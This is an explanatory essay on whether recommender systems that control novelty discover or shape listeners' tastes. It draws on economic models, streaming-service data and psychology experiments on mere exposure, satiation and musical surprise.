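# Does a system that controls novelty serve people's tastes or create them?

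## Novelty, liking and the systems that choose what comes next

A recommender is a system that chooses which songs, films, news stories or products to offer a person. Its choices also determine how many of the items are unfamiliar and how they are spaced, which together make up the novelty dose. Psychologists have found that familiarity and surprise themselves affect how much people enjoy things, so a system meant to satisfy people's tastes may also be changing them.

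A hypothetical listener, Ruth, mostly plays pop and soul. Her streaming service starts adding two or three unfamiliar jazz tracks a day to her feed. A month later she plays jazz often and looks some of it up herself. She may have had the taste all along and only now discovered it, or hearing the music may have given it to her. She may have learned how to listen to jazz. It is also possible that Ruth didn't change and the service got better at picking jazz tracks. The service's logs would look much the same in all four cases.

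### Why someone comes to play more jazz

A taste, or preference, is a lasting disposition to enjoy some things more than others. In taste discovery, Ruth already had a taste for jazz before the first track played, but did not know it. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026) formalize this idea in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?* Their consumer's tastes are a fixed list of numbers, one for each good, which she cannot observe directly. Each time she consumes a bundle of goods, she feels a known baseline of pleasure, plus the sum of her tastes for whatever the bundle held, plus some random noise. She estimates the numbers from her history of bundles and pleasures by least squares, the ordinary method of fitting a line to data. She chooses by these estimates, which change with experience while her tastes stay the same.

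The provider in this model cannot change Ruth's tastes, but he decides which goods she experiences together. Suppose she thinks soul is worth 5 to her and jazz 1, when each is really worth 3. She expects an evening with equal parts of both to give her 6, and (noise aside) it does, so she learns nothing however many such evenings she has. An evening of jazz alone gives her 3 where she expected 1, so she learns that she undervalued it. Della Lena and colleagues prove the general result that people learn most from one good at a time and stop learning when they get bundles in which their errors cancel. A provider who knows neither Ruth's tastes nor her estimates can still slow her learning by serving more of what already dominates her history. The model also produces shifting and locally inconsistent judgements, which psychologists often take as a sign that people construct their preferences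 as they go, so someone discovering her tastes can look to an observer much like someone forming them.

Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2025), in *A Theory of Preference Discovery*, point out that trying a new thing means giving up the chance to enjoy a known one, and they show that people will therefore never learn their preferences for some goods. On this view, a feed that plays jazz between soul tracks gets Ruth to try music she would not have tried on her own.

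In taste formation, the exposure changes the taste. The best-known route is the mere exposure effect, a rise in liking from repeated contact alone, without reward or new information. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, write it as a one-line rule:

new taste = old taste + γ × (item − old taste)

Taste and item are both points in the same space of musical features, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Each play moves the listener's taste that fraction of the way towards the item, whether or not she enjoyed it. With γ at 0.1, a value from their simulations, seven plays of one track move her taste more than half of the way to it. Curmei and colleagues offer the rule as a simple form for others to test, and do not claim that it fits real listeners well. They also model a listener whose taste moves towards things that turn out better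 than she expected and away from things that turn out worse, and another whose taste drifts back to a personal baseline whatever the service plays. If Ruth's taste drifts back like this, the effect of her month of jazz will fade, and it would be wrong to call it a new taste. An induced preference shift is a lasting change in taste caused by the service's own choices.

The skill explanation is older. The economist Alfred Marshall observed that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, replied that his taste need not change. In their account, people produce "music appreciation" from listening time and skill, and past listening adds to their skill. An hour with a bebop record gives Ruth little in the first week, when she cannot follow the tune under the solo, and more in the fourth. She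 now needs fewer hours to produce the same appreciation, so she chooses more of it, though her underlying wants are the same.

How much this differs from forming a taste depends partly on how we classify the change. A listener who has learned to follow bebop enjoys it more, and most people would say that her taste had grown; Stigler and Becker classify the same change as a gain in skill. They conceded that their thesis can't be proved directly and asked economists to judge it by how much it explains. Still, there is some reason to keep skill separate, because it ought to carry over to jazz that Ruth has never heard, whereas the effect of repetition alone might stay closer to the tracks that the service repeated.

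The most ordinary explanation is that only the selection improved. In the first week the service played her free jazz, which she skipped. By the fourth week, her skips had led it to play piano trios, which she would have enjoyed on day one. These explanations can all be true at once, and some mixture seems likely in a real listener.

Liking can also fall through satiation, a temporary drop after repeated exposure to the same thing. Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2022), in *Discovery Dynamics*, looked for satiation in the logs of a large streaming service. They studied 124 tracks from seven albums released on 19 November 2021, and the 125,000 users who were exposed to at least one of those tracks 40 times within two months. The probability that a user played a track past thirty seconds rose at first, peaked at about the twelfth exposure and then declined. For 30 classic rock albums, which most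 users would already have known, it only declined. The changes were small. The curve fitted to the new releases rises from about 79% to just under 80%, then falls to about 75% by the fortieth exposure. Sguerra and colleagues note that anyone who hears a new song forty times in two months is probably a fan. Playing past thirty seconds is also a rough measure of enjoyment.

So if Ruth plays less jazz after a month of listening to it heavily, she hasn't necessarily lost her taste for it. She may also have turned to jazz partly because she was tired of soul.

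### Novelty, surprise and uncertainty

An item is novel to a person who has not encountered it before, and it becomes familiar with exposure. Streaming researchers usually measure novelty by how much previously unknown content a user plays, as *Familiarizing with Music* (Moscati, Afchar and colleagues, 2025) does. But a service has a record only of what Ruth has played there. She may have heard a track on the radio for years without playing it on her account, which is why Sguerra and colleagues chose newly released albums.

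Surprise is a matter of expectation: how improbable an event was, given what the person had learned to expect. A new pop song can be novel and contain almost no surprise, if every chord is the one she would have guessed. Uncertainty is how unsure she was before the event, or the average surprise that she could expect. The two come apart easily. Near the end of a nursery tune Ruth has little doubt about the last note, so a wrong one is a large surprise. In the middle of a loose improvisation a dozen notes may seem about equally likely to her; her uncertainty is high, and whichever note comes is only moderately surprising. (Both Della Lena and colleagues and Curmei and colleagues use "surprise" for pleasure that turns out greater or smaller than expected. That is a different quantity, since a wholly predictable song can still be better than she thought it would be.)

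### Liking, choice and engagement

Liking is the pleasure a person feels or reports. Choice is what they pick from the options they have. Engagement is recorded behaviour, such as clicks, plays and time spent. Someone who falls asleep to a playlist of soft piano at eleven and wakes at seven has made one choice and logged eight hours of engagement, but has felt hardly any pleasure in the music.

Spotify's *Exclude from Your Taste Profile* (2023) is an engineer's account of this case. Sleep music made up more than 30% of the engineer's listening, so Discover Weekly, the service's personalised playlist for finding music, filled up with drowsy piano, even though the engineer played upbeat electronic music, funk and West African tracks by day. Spotify's systems had treated every stream as "representative" of the listener's taste. That assumption failed when people played music to sleep or work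 out, played it for children or guests, or shared an account.

In February 2023 Spotify added a button that stops plays from a given playlist from counting toward recommendations. More than 20 million people had used it by that autumn. On average, they played about 4% more music from recommendations than before and nearly 10% more music overall. People who look for such a button are not typical listeners, so the size of the gain is hard to interpret. The measure is also a little odd, because Spotify was trying to fix a mismatch between what people played and what they liked, but judged the fix by counting plays.

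The gap extends beyond sleepers. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) derives two ways that the content people spend the most time on can differ from the content that benefits them most. It may keep them hooked, or it may take longer to give them what they came for, as when a long series of instructional videos teaches no more than a short one would.

Asking people what they like helps up to a point. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the stated interests of 698 news readers with their clicks. For 77% of them, the category they clicked most was among the interests they had named, but on average their profiles gave that category only about 14% of the weight. In 2026 Spotify also began to let some paying listeners inspect and correct their Taste Profile, which the company calls its "interpretation of your taste". By September, eligible listeners could say in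 words what they wanted to hear next, as described in Hypebot's *Spotify Now Lets Listeners Tell Its Algorithm What They Want* (2026). But if Ruth is still discovering her taste, she can only tell the service her current estimate of it, which may be wrong.

In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue that research on recommenders has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare relate. The usual view is that the system estimates what people prefer and so recommends what is good for them. A night of piano music shows that this view needs at least two further inferences, from plays to preferences and from preferences to welfare.

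### How a recommender produces its own evidence

An optimizer is a system that chooses actions to raise a measured score, such as total listening time. A recommender is an optimizer that chooses what to show. Teaching slides from the ACM Europe Digital Humanism Summer School (2026) describe the usual sequence. The system gathers candidate items, often thousands, and estimates the probability that the user will click, watch to the end, like, comment on or ignore each one. It then combines each item's probabilities into a weighted sum and fills the feed with the highest-scoring items.

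The estimates come mainly from past behaviour. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, note that the industry has largely moved away from users' ratings because they were worse at predicting what users would do. To fill the gaps in one person's record, many systems use collaborative filtering, which assumes that people who have behaved alike will like the same things. If listeners with histories like Ruth's went on to play Bill Evans, the system recommends him to Ruth.

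A recommender's arithmetic can be simple. The one that Curmei and colleagues simulate keeps a list of numbers for the user and another for each item. To predict a rating, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. If the actual rating is higher than predicted, the system shifts the user's numbers towards the item's, and if it is lower, away from them. It makes the same correction whether its old estimate of the user was wrong or the user has changed since.

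What Ruth plays also depends on what the service offered her. The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) describes a feedback loop in which users produce data, the data train a model, and the model's recommendations affect what users do next. This loop can make the system's estimates of users' tastes wrong even if those tastes never change. The thesis *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) gives the simplest case. An algorithm finds that a user prefers one item to another, recommends the preferred item more, collects more data about it and less about the other, and trains on this uneven data. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) shows that a system which ignores this dependence can wrongly infer that two users have the same preferences. If Ruth and a neighbour both get pop in the first week and both play it, both will get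 more pop, and the system may never detect that they differ over jazz.

If exposure does form tastes, it adds a second feedback loop to the statistical one. The service plays jazz, Ruth comes to like jazz, her listening raises the estimate of how much she likes it, and the service plays more. The estimate may then be perfectly accurate because the service's choices shaped her taste.

Even Ruth's own searches depend on her feed, because that is how she knows the names she types. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) models such autonomous choices separately from recommended ones, and lets the user choose only among items she is aware of.

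### Who could tell a found taste from a made one

Whether the service served Ruth's taste or created it breaks into three questions, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

An outside researcher can't tell discovery from formation using Ruth's plays alone, because all the explanations above predict that she will play more jazz. Comparing her with similar listeners who never got the jazz could show that the exposure mattered, but that wouldn't distinguish the two, since both need exposure.

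A recommender system is better placed than most researchers to test whether it serves Ruth's tastes or creates them, because it decides what she hears next. But its data mostly record her behaviour, not her pleasure. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, add that once an algorithm keeps retraining on its own results, it is hard to know whether the system has learned about its users, the users have changed, or the system has taught them to behave in ways that raise its score.

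If a system is scored on listening time, an hour of jazz counts the same whether Ruth found the taste herself or the service created it, so the score doesn't reward telling the two apart. Ashton and Franklin think the problem is worse, because a recommender trained to maximise engagement has an incentive to change what users prefer, and it can predict users better if it makes them more predictable. "Incentive" here means only that some changes in the user would raise the score, and the software doesn't have to intend them.

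Whether a service can be said to serve a taste that it formed is a separate, moral question. Ruth may be glad of her jazz even if the service formed her taste for it.

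## Laboratory experiments on repeated exposure

Ruth's listening history can't show whether the jazz changed her taste, because the service chose the jazz based on her earlier listening. Psychologists avoid this problem by choosing the items themselves and randomly varying how often each person encounters each one. If people then rate the items they encountered more often higher, the repetition caused the difference.

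The standard method comes from *The Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968), by the social psychologist Robert Zajonc. He began by observing that people tend to like common things. When he asked high-school students to rate ten flowers, their ratings closely followed how often each flower's name appeared in print. But he saw that this didn't show whether the liking or the frequency came first. Growers may plant many roses because people like them, or people may like roses because they see so many. Play counts on a streaming service are ambiguous in the same way.

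### Zajonc's experiments

Zajonc told 72 people that they would practise pronouncing foreign words. The words were twelve seven-letter nonsense words, such as "lokanta" and "zabulon". Each person saw two of them 25 times, two 10 times, two 5 times, two twice and two once, in random order, and never saw the other two. Each time, the word appeared for about two seconds, and the person repeated it after the experimenter read it aloud. After these 86 trials, Zajonc said that the words were Turkish adjectives and asked people to guess how good the meaning of each one was, on a scale from 0 to 6.

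He rotated the words, so that a word one person saw 25 times was new to another. Some words sounded better than others, but all twelve got higher ratings from people who had seen them at least five times than from those who had seen them at most twice. If frequency made no difference, a result that uniform would occur about once in 4,000 attempts.

Saying a word gets easier with practice, and that alone might have made the frequent words seem better. So Zajonc repeated the experiment with invented Chinese-style characters, which people only looked at, and found the same effect for eleven of the twelve. Both experiments had asked only about meaning, so in a third he showed students yearbook photographs of men from another university and asked how much they might like each man. Nine of the twelve photographs were rated higher when students had seen them more often. Across the three experiments,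 average ratings rose by about one point, from between 2.56 and 2.79 for unseen items to between 3.61 and 3.78 for items seen 25 times.

Ratings rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from one exposure to two added about as much as going from ten to twenty. Repetition therefore raises ratings of new things much faster than ratings of well-known things, which hardly change. Zajonc used this to explain why two other researchers had found no effect when they repeated ordinary English words. People had already seen those words perhaps a thousand times, so another ten made no difference.

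Taste discovery does not easily explain these results. A made-up word has no hidden merit to discover, and if people had been learning how much they liked each word, ratings should have fallen for some words and risen for others. The repetition itself raised the ratings, either by changing what people liked or by changing how they answered. But nonsense words can rule out discovery only because they contain so little to like, which also makes them a poor stand-in for songs.

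### The shape of the curve

In 1989 the psychologist Robert Bornstein combined 208 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking, which means exposure accounted for about 7% (0.26 squared) of the variation in ratings. He found larger effects with complex items, brief exposures, relatively few repetitions, and a delay before the rating, according to the summary in *Liking and Memory for Musical Stimuli as a Function of Exposure* (Szpunar, Schellenberg and Pliner, 2004). He also found a moderate effect when several items alternated in one session, and no significant effect when people saw a single item over and over.

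Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017), in *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect*, studied how liking changes as exposures accumulate, using 268 curves from 81 articles. The general pattern had a positive slope and a negative quadratic term. In its simplest form, that is

liking = a + b × n − c × n²

where n is the number of exposures and a is the liking for an item nobody has seen yet. The b term makes liking rise. The quadratic term, −c × n², is negligible at first, but it grows with the square of n, so each exposure adds less than the last until further exposures start to take liking away. The peak comes at n = b/(2c). If b were 0.024 and c were 0.0002, the first ten exposures would add 0.22 points, the ten leading up to the sixtieth would add only 0.02, and from there liking would fall. This is the inverted U.

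Those values are invented, but a peak near sixty is plausible. Mrkva and Van Boven (2020), in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, cite a meta-analysis by Montoya and colleagues for roughly that figure in experiments like their own. Van Dessel, Mertens and colleagues, in *Mere Exposure Effects on Implicit Stimulus Evaluation*, cite the same meta-analysis, along with older work, as evidence that the effect starts to shrink after only ten or twenty presentations. The turning point probably depends a good deal on the material. A negative quadratic term also doesn't prove that liking ever fell, because a curve that climbs and then levels off, as Zajonc's did, produces one too.

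Montoya and colleagues found the inverted U for all kinds of visual items but not for sounds. Most experiments on music may have stopped too early to show whether listeners tire of it. According to Szpunar and colleagues, psychologists had published only about twenty studies of exposure to music in the previous hundred years, and only two used more than twenty presentations.

In one experiment, Szpunar and colleagues played 50 students short strings of piano notes 4, 16 or 64 times. Thirty students had to count the notes. The other twenty heard them softly in the left ear while a narrator read a novel in the right, and pressed one button at every "the" and another at every "and". These distracted students liked the strings more with repetition. Among the students who counted, liking barely changed, staying between 3.72 and 3.85 on a seven-point scale, although by the end they were almost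 certain which strings they had heard before. When the researchers used recordings of real music, people who heard it in the background again liked it more with repetition, while people who listened closely liked it more at first and then less.

Listeners in the laboratory do tire of repeated music, and paying attention to it seems to be the cause. Ruth might like a track more each time it plays while she cooks, long after she would have tired of it by listening closely through headphones, but the service logs a play in both cases.

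Other experiments have also found satiation inconsistently. In 1972, Zajonc and three colleagues found that ratings of art reproductions rose over the first five exposures and then fell steadily, but ratings of nonsense syllables and photographs of men never fell. In two other studies, Zajonc and his colleagues saw no decline even after 80 exposures. The timing of the ratings may explain some of the disagreement. *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images* (2026) contrasts studies of aesthetic fatigue, in which people judge an image every time it appears and their ratings tend to drop, with mere exposure studies, in which people usually see everything first and judge it afterwards.

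### Why repetition might raise liking

Psychologists disagree about the mechanism, and some of the candidates would not involve a change of taste at all.

One explanation is fluency, the ease with which a person takes something in. A character that first looked like a tangle of strokes is easy to take in by the twentieth showing, and a person asked how much she likes it would mistake that ease for liking. If so, repetition should affect other judgements too, and it does. People call a repeated shape brighter when asked about brightness and darker when asked about darkness. Repeated statements also seem truer, by about 0.37 of a standard deviation over 182 studies, according to *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (2026).

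The mistake should also be easier to make when people don't remember the item, since someone who remembers it can attribute the ease to having seen it before. In 1980 William Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc flashed polygons on a screen for a thousandth of a second, five times each. People later preferred the old polygon to a new one 60% of the time, but recognised the old one only 48% of the time, no better than guessing. This is one of the best-known results in the field, but Fox and Burns (1993), in *The mere exposure effect for stimuli presented below recognition threshold*, found no such effect in three experiments for items that people didn't recognise.

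In another version of the theory, ease is itself pleasant, so a repeated item gives more pleasure and no mistake is involved. *The face of illusory truth* (2025) lends this some support. When people met repeated statements, their frowning muscles relaxed, a sign of positive feeling and reduced effort, and the response weakened as the gap between presentations grew. But people were judging whether the statements were true, so the link to liking is indirect.

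Zajonc's own explanation was wariness. An animal does well to be careful around something new, and the caution fades if nothing bad follows. He projected nonsense words onto a screen and measured the electrical response of people's skin, which indicates arousal. The response to a word shrank as it was repeated and levelled off after seven or eight showings. That fits his account, although fading interest would produce the same result. *Mere Exposure Effect Is Sometimes Insensitive to Mood Inductions* separately lists a similar explanation, that people dislike uncertainty and repetition reduces it. If Zajonc was right, people learn something true about the item, that it is harmless. This is closer to discovering a taste than to forming one, because Ruth would have been able to enjoy the jazz all along, but a slight unease stopped her.

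The psychologist Daniel Berlyne's two-factor account offers a reason for liking to fall again, which wariness can't explain. He held that people most enjoy a moderate level of stimulation. Something new or complicated is too much at first, and liking rises as it becomes familiar. Boredom grows at the same time, and when it outweighs the gain from familiarity, liking drops. The account predicts that liking follows an inverted U, peaking later for complex items because they take longer to become familiar. This fits the curves from the visual experiments and the ratings from people who listened closely to real music. It fits less well with the students who counted piano notes. Szpunar and colleagues expected the counting to bore them, and after 64 hearings of a string of at most nine notes it presumably had, but the students' ratings did not fall.

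Mrkva and Van Boven argue that whether an item stands out from the others around it matters more than the number of exposures, which all these accounts emphasize. They showed 192 people slideshows in which some items appeared nine times. For some people, nine was the most any item appeared, and for the rest it was the least, because other items appeared 18 or 27 times. People liked items more when they ranked higher in frequency within the slideshow, and the raw number of showings had no significant effect. The differences were small (the most frequent items averaged 0.22 and the least frequent 0.05, on a scale where zero was neutral). In another of their experiments, some people saw every item equally often, and liking still rose a little with the number of showings. But if relative exposure does matter more, the share of jazz in Ruth's feed could affect her more than the number of jazz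 tracks.

### Rehearsal, memory and faces

Kirby (2014), in *Mental Rehearsal Increases Liking for Repeatedly Exposed Stimuli*, found that repeated exposure increased liking more when people actively kept the item in mind, whereas the fluency account implies that exposure works best when people are barely thinking about the item. Students watched letters appear one at a time and had to keep four of them in mind so that they could respond to them correctly. Four other letters appeared just as often. Afterwards the students preferred the letters they had kept in mind, even when the task required a key press only for the other four. Abstract images gave the same result. In later experiments students liked rehearsed items best, items they had merely seen next, and new items least, so exposure alone increased liking and active attention increased it further. Ruth may come to like a tune she hums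 on the way to work more than one that only plays in the background.

Memory also helped in three online experiments by Van Dessel and colleagues, in which 3,623 volunteers in all saw made-up words or unknown food brands up to twelve times. Repetition robustly increased liking only among those who correctly remembered which item had appeared more often, even though they should have been best at recognizing that an item felt easy to process because they had seen it before.

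The experiments also tested whether exposure changes liking or merely what people say they like. Some volunteers took the Implicit Association Test, which compares how quickly people sort an item together with good words and together with bad ones. The frequent word had a small advantage, even when volunteers took the test before being asked what they liked, which is some evidence of a real change in evaluation. But another timed test showed no effect, and in the ordinary ratings the frequent word led by only 0.13 points on a nine-point scale, far less than Zajonc's full point, even allowing for the smaller number of exposures.

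Several recent attempts to show that repeated exposure makes people like faces more have found no effect. *Study challenges idea that we prefer faces we've seen more often* (Young, 2022) reports four experiments by Jason Chow and colleagues, who had hoped to use the effect to help older people settle into care homes. Each experiment had 50 adults aged 18 to 35 and 50 aged about 65 to 80. They saw 24 faces, some more often than others, and named the gender each time as an attention check. Five to ten minutes later, they rated those faces and 24 new ones. Repetition made no difference in any experiment, and the analysis gave "substantial evidence against" an effect. Both age groups preferred the younger faces, so the ratings could detect a preference. Chow and colleagues suggest that people may be reluctant to say they like or dislike someone based on a photograph, but would not be reluctant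 to judge a song.

Newer results are mixed. In *Gaze cues (repeatedly) fail to influence person evaluation* (2025), 31 people rated faces at each of ten exposures, and the analysis gave strong evidence that their liking did not change. However, the sample was small, and collecting ratings at every exposure tends to produce flat or falling curves. In *Prior brief meditation reduces distractor inhibition during cognitive interference* (2024), people who had just meditated showed the usual effect, rating familiar faces about 0.3 points above new ones. The control group, whose conditions were closest to an ordinary mere exposure experiment, showed no effect. In *Does learning more about others impact liking them?*, Horsham, Haydock-Symonds and colleagues (2025) repeated a well-known set of studies on whether familiarity breeds contempt with 801 students and found only weak support for the idea.

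Kirby suspects that other failures may have gone unpublished. If so, Bornstein's estimate of 0.26 is too high. Repetition still seems likely to have some effect, since experiments have found one with many kinds of material, but a service shouldn't count on it to make any particular thing popular.

### Paintings and new foods

Looking again can reveal much more about a painting than about a nonsense word. In 2003 James Cutting, a psychologist at Cornell University, reported an experiment with French Impressionist art. People generally preferred the paintings that books reproduce most often. During a lecture course, Cutting showed his students lesser-known paintings for a few seconds at a time, without comment, and more often than the famous ones. By the end of the course, their preference for the famous ones had disappeared. He concluded that people like the famous paintings partly because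 they keep seeing them, which helps maintain the artistic canon.

But the lesser-known Impressionists were good painters too. Cutting's students may have discovered on the third or fourth look that they liked these pictures, in which case the exposure revealed a taste rather than forming one.

In 2013, Aaron Meskin, Mark Phelan, Margaret Moore and Matthew Kieran tried to separate the effect of repetition from that of quality by using paintings they considered bad. They compared works by Thomas Kinkade, an American painter of glowing cottages, with works by the Victorian painter John Everett Millais. The more often students saw Kinkade's paintings, the less they liked them, contrary to the idea that repetition alone raises liking. Their liking for Millais's paintings did not decline in the same way. Meskin and colleagues took this to mean that repeated viewing helps people see how good or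 bad a painting is.

This is the best laboratory evidence for discovery, but it has other explanations. A sweet, simple picture might bore people sooner than an intricate one, as Berlyne would predict, whatever its merit. Mrkva and Van Boven cite the Kinkade result to argue that exposure makes people's evaluations more extreme as well as more favourable. With a painting that people dislike, these two effects work in opposite directions, so liking can fall without anyone having learned anything about the painting. The experiment also used only one painter for each category, which makes it harder still to choose between these explanations, since Kinkade and Millais differ in plenty of ways besides quality. The experiment does rule out a simple rule by which every exposure adds liking. A recommender that kept playing Ruth bad jazz might well make her like it less.

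Food also helps separate the explanations, because a child can see a fruit without learning how it tastes. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* (2025) notes in passing that young children generally come to prefer fruits and vegetables they have tasted repeatedly. In 1987, Leann Birch and colleagues compared tasting with looking, using fruits that were new to the children. Repeated looking made children prefer the look of a fruit, but they came to prefer its taste only if they had tasted it.

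This partly fits discovery, since nobody can tell whether she likes papaya by looking at it. But discovery alone doesn't easily explain the effect of repetition. A child learns most of what there is to know about a fruit from one bite, and children who tasted several fruits should have ended up liking some of them less. For liking to rise on average, the children must have started out expecting too little. Wary toddlers may well do that, in which case the result again looks like discovery, helped by Zajonc's learned safety. The experiment doesn't settle which explanation is right, but it does give a practical reason to distinguish items that a service displays from items that a person consumes. Ruth could come to like an album cover after scrolling past it thirty times without hearing the music.

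### Whether the effects last and spread

Most of these experiments ended within the hour, too soon to show a lasting change in taste. Szpunar and colleagues' session with the piano notes took at most twenty minutes, ratings included. But Bornstein found that a delay before the rating strengthens the effect, which suggests that it isn't just a passing state. In 1937 Abraham Maslow showed people fifteen paintings on four successive days, and six days later they preferred these to fifteen unfamiliar paintings by the same artists. Maslow's controls were loose by later standards, though, and six days is still a short time for judging a lasting taste in music.

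If Ruth has acquired a taste for jazz, she should enjoy jazz that she has never heard, but Zajonc's design tests only the items that people saw. This limitation matters a great deal for films, because few people watch the same film ten times, and a service that wants to change someone's taste in films has to do it with different ones. Kirby describes an experiment from 2000 in which Jennifer Monahan, Sheila Murphy and Zajonc found that repeated exposure raised liking for similar items that people had never seen. That looks like the beginning of a taste, but liking also rose for some items that were not similar. Szpunar and colleagues note that people's mood improved as well, so the repetition may have just put people in a better mood, which made them like whatever came next more.

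Classroom studies with real records are closer to Ruth's case. In the 1920s, Moore and Gilliland played their students classical and jazz records once a week for 25 weeks. The students came to like the classical records more, but their liking for the jazz did not change. Zajonc reviewed this and similar studies, and thought the general pattern was fairly consistent but the methods were poor. Teachers often ran the sessions, sometimes announced their own preferences first, and let students call out their opinions to each other.

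A streaming service could test whether repetition raises plays by taking a dozen new tracks and randomly assigning which listeners get each one often and which seldom, as Zajonc did with words. To learn whether repetition also raises liking, it would have to ask listeners, because people can pay more attention to things they like less. Zajonc reports that his colleague Albert Harrison measured how much one group of people explored various words, characters and faces, and how much another group liked them. The correlations ranged from −0.60 to −0.69, so the items that the first group explored most tended to be the ones that the second group liked least. People look longest at what they don't yet know, so a service that treated attention as enjoyment would overestimate how much people like new things.

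## Laboratory experiments on surprise and musical pleasure

Experiments on repetition count how often a person has encountered an item, but they don't measure what she has learned to expect from it. In music, researchers can estimate a listener's expectations chord by chord and compare them with how pleasant she finds each chord. If pleasure depends on surprise, Ruth might come to enjoy jazz because she has learned what to expect from it, while the amount of surprise she likes stays the same.

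### Measuring surprise and uncertainty

The surprise of an event depends on the probability p that the listener gave it beforehand:

surprise = −log₂ p

Suppose Ruth is listening to a song in C major, and five chords could come next. Based on the music she has heard, she gives G a probability of 1/2, F 1/4, A minor 1/8, and D and E-flat 1/16 each. Each halving of the probability adds one bit of surprise, so G would carry 1 bit, F 2 bits, and E-flat 4 bits.

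Uncertainty is the entropy of the whole set of probabilities, which is the average surprise she should expect:

uncertainty = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum includes every chord that could come next. For Ruth it is (1/2 × 1) + (1/4 × 2) + (1/8 × 3) + (1/16 × 4) + (1/16 × 4), or 1.875 bits. It would be about 2.3 bits if she thought all five chords equally likely, and zero if she were sure of one.

Researchers can't measure these probabilities directly in a listener, so most estimate them with a computer model called IDyOM (Information Dynamics of Music). It counts how often each note or chord followed the ones before it in a large collection of music, which stands in for years of listening. It makes a second estimate from the current piece so far, so a phrase that keeps returning becomes more probable, and then combines the two. Hansen and Pearce (2014), in *Predictive uncertainty in auditory sequence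 processing*, checked a model of this kind against people's own sense of uncertainty, using 24 fragments of melody, half with high entropy and half with low. Listeners were less sure how the high-entropy fragments would continue, and the difference was larger for musicians.

### The Wundt curve

In the nineteenth century Wilhelm Wundt, a founder of experimental psychology, drew a curve in which feeling grows with the intensity of a stimulus, peaks and then falls. Berlyne later named it the Wundt curve, as beim Graben (2025) recounts in *Pragmatic information of aesthetic appraisal*. Berlyne replaced intensity with "arousal potential", which covers novelty, complexity and anything else about a stimulus that tends to arouse people. Pleasure peaks at a moderate level of arousal potential and eventually turns into displeasure at higher levels, forming an inverted U.

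*Harmonic Structure Predicts the Enjoyment of Uplifting Trance Music* (Agres, Herremans and colleagues, 2017) quotes a passage in which Berlyne linked this curve to the rise and fall in liking that he expected from repetition. Repetition moves the item along the curve without necessarily changing the curve.

Beim Graben describes a formula with this shape, which multiplies an event's surprise by its probability. An E-flat chord with a probability of 1/16 scores 4 × 1/16, or 0.25. If its probability rises to 1/4, it scores 2 × 1/4, or 0.5. The score peaks at about 0.53, when the probability is about 0.37, and falls to zero when the chord is certain. The formula is a useful illustration, but real listeners may well prefer a different amount of surprise.

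Experiments often don't find the full inverted U. In 2017, Chmiel and Schubert reviewed 57 studies of how liking relates to complexity or familiarity, according to *Relationships Between Surprise, Liking, and Error Perception in Musical Listening* (Korkor, Noreika and colleagues, 2025). Fifteen studies strongly supported the inverted U. In another 35, liking only rose or only fell, and the reviewers counted these as compatible with the curve because an experiment may cover just one side of the peak. That is generous, because the same results would be expected if there were no peak.

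Genre may also affect how much repetition listeners enjoy. Agres and colleagues played 56 half-minute excerpts of uplifting trance, a highly repetitive kind of dance music, to 20 people who had listened to trance before. Enjoyment broadly followed the Wundt curve, but listeners also liked some of the most repetitive excerpts.

### Surprise and uncertainty together

An unexpected chord may feel different to a listener who was sure of what was coming than to one who had no idea, but the curve doesn't make this distinction. In 2019 Benjamin Gold and colleagues tested the effect of uncertainty with melodies taken from real pieces. They used IDyOM to calculate the average surprise and uncertainty of each melody and asked 43 people how much they liked it. They then repeated the experiment with 27 others, who heard the same melodies seven times. In both groups, liking followed an inverted U for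 surprise and for uncertainty. People also preferred surprising melodies when uncertainty was low and unsurprising ones when it was high.

Vincent Cheung and colleagues found a similar pattern with chords in the same year. *The Science of a Billboard Hit Song* (Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences, 2019) describes how they trained a model on about 80,000 chords from 745 American chart songs, then played 39 adults the chord progressions of 30 of the songs, without the tune or the words, at 2.4 seconds per chord. The listeners moved a slider to show how pleasant each chord was. Afterwards, none of them could name a song. They gave their highest ratings to surprising chords that came when uncertainty was low, and to unsurprising chords that came when it was high.

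Cheung, Harrison and colleagues (2024) reanalysed these ratings in *Cognitive and sensory expectations independently shape musical expectancy and pleasure*, and their figures suggest a less balanced pattern. At average uncertainty, a chord one standard deviation more surprising than another was 0.31 standard deviations less pleasant. This difference shrank by about 0.10 for each standard deviation of uncertainty below average. At that rate, surprise would begin to add to pleasure only when uncertainty was about three standard deviations below average, when a listener would be almost certain of the next chord. Their statistical model assumes straight-line effects, which may be inaccurate at the extremes. But for most of the chords, listeners apparently preferred the expected one, and confidence about what would come next mainly made surprises less unpleasant.

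Cheung and colleagues also found that two kinds of surprise had opposite effects on pleasure. One is how improbable a chord is given the harmony a listener has learned over years. The other is how much the chord's sound differs from the last few seconds of music, which doesn't depend on that learning. Listeners found improbable chords less pleasant and contrasting chords slightly more pleasant. A service that measured only how different each track sounds from the last would miss this distinction.

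In the brain-imaging follow-up, *Auditory and reward structures reflect the pleasure of musical expectancies during naturalistic listening* (2023), Gold, Pearce and colleagues played 50 half-minute melodies on a synthesized flute to 24 people in a scanner. The listeners rated their liking continuously with a joystick. Again they preferred low uncertainty with moderate surprise, or high uncertainty with low surprise. Liking followed an inverted U as uncertainty increased, but it only fell as surprise increased. Gold and colleagues suggest that the scanner's noise may have made listeners favour calmer melodies, or that the study may have included too few very simple melodies to show the rising half of the curve for surprise.

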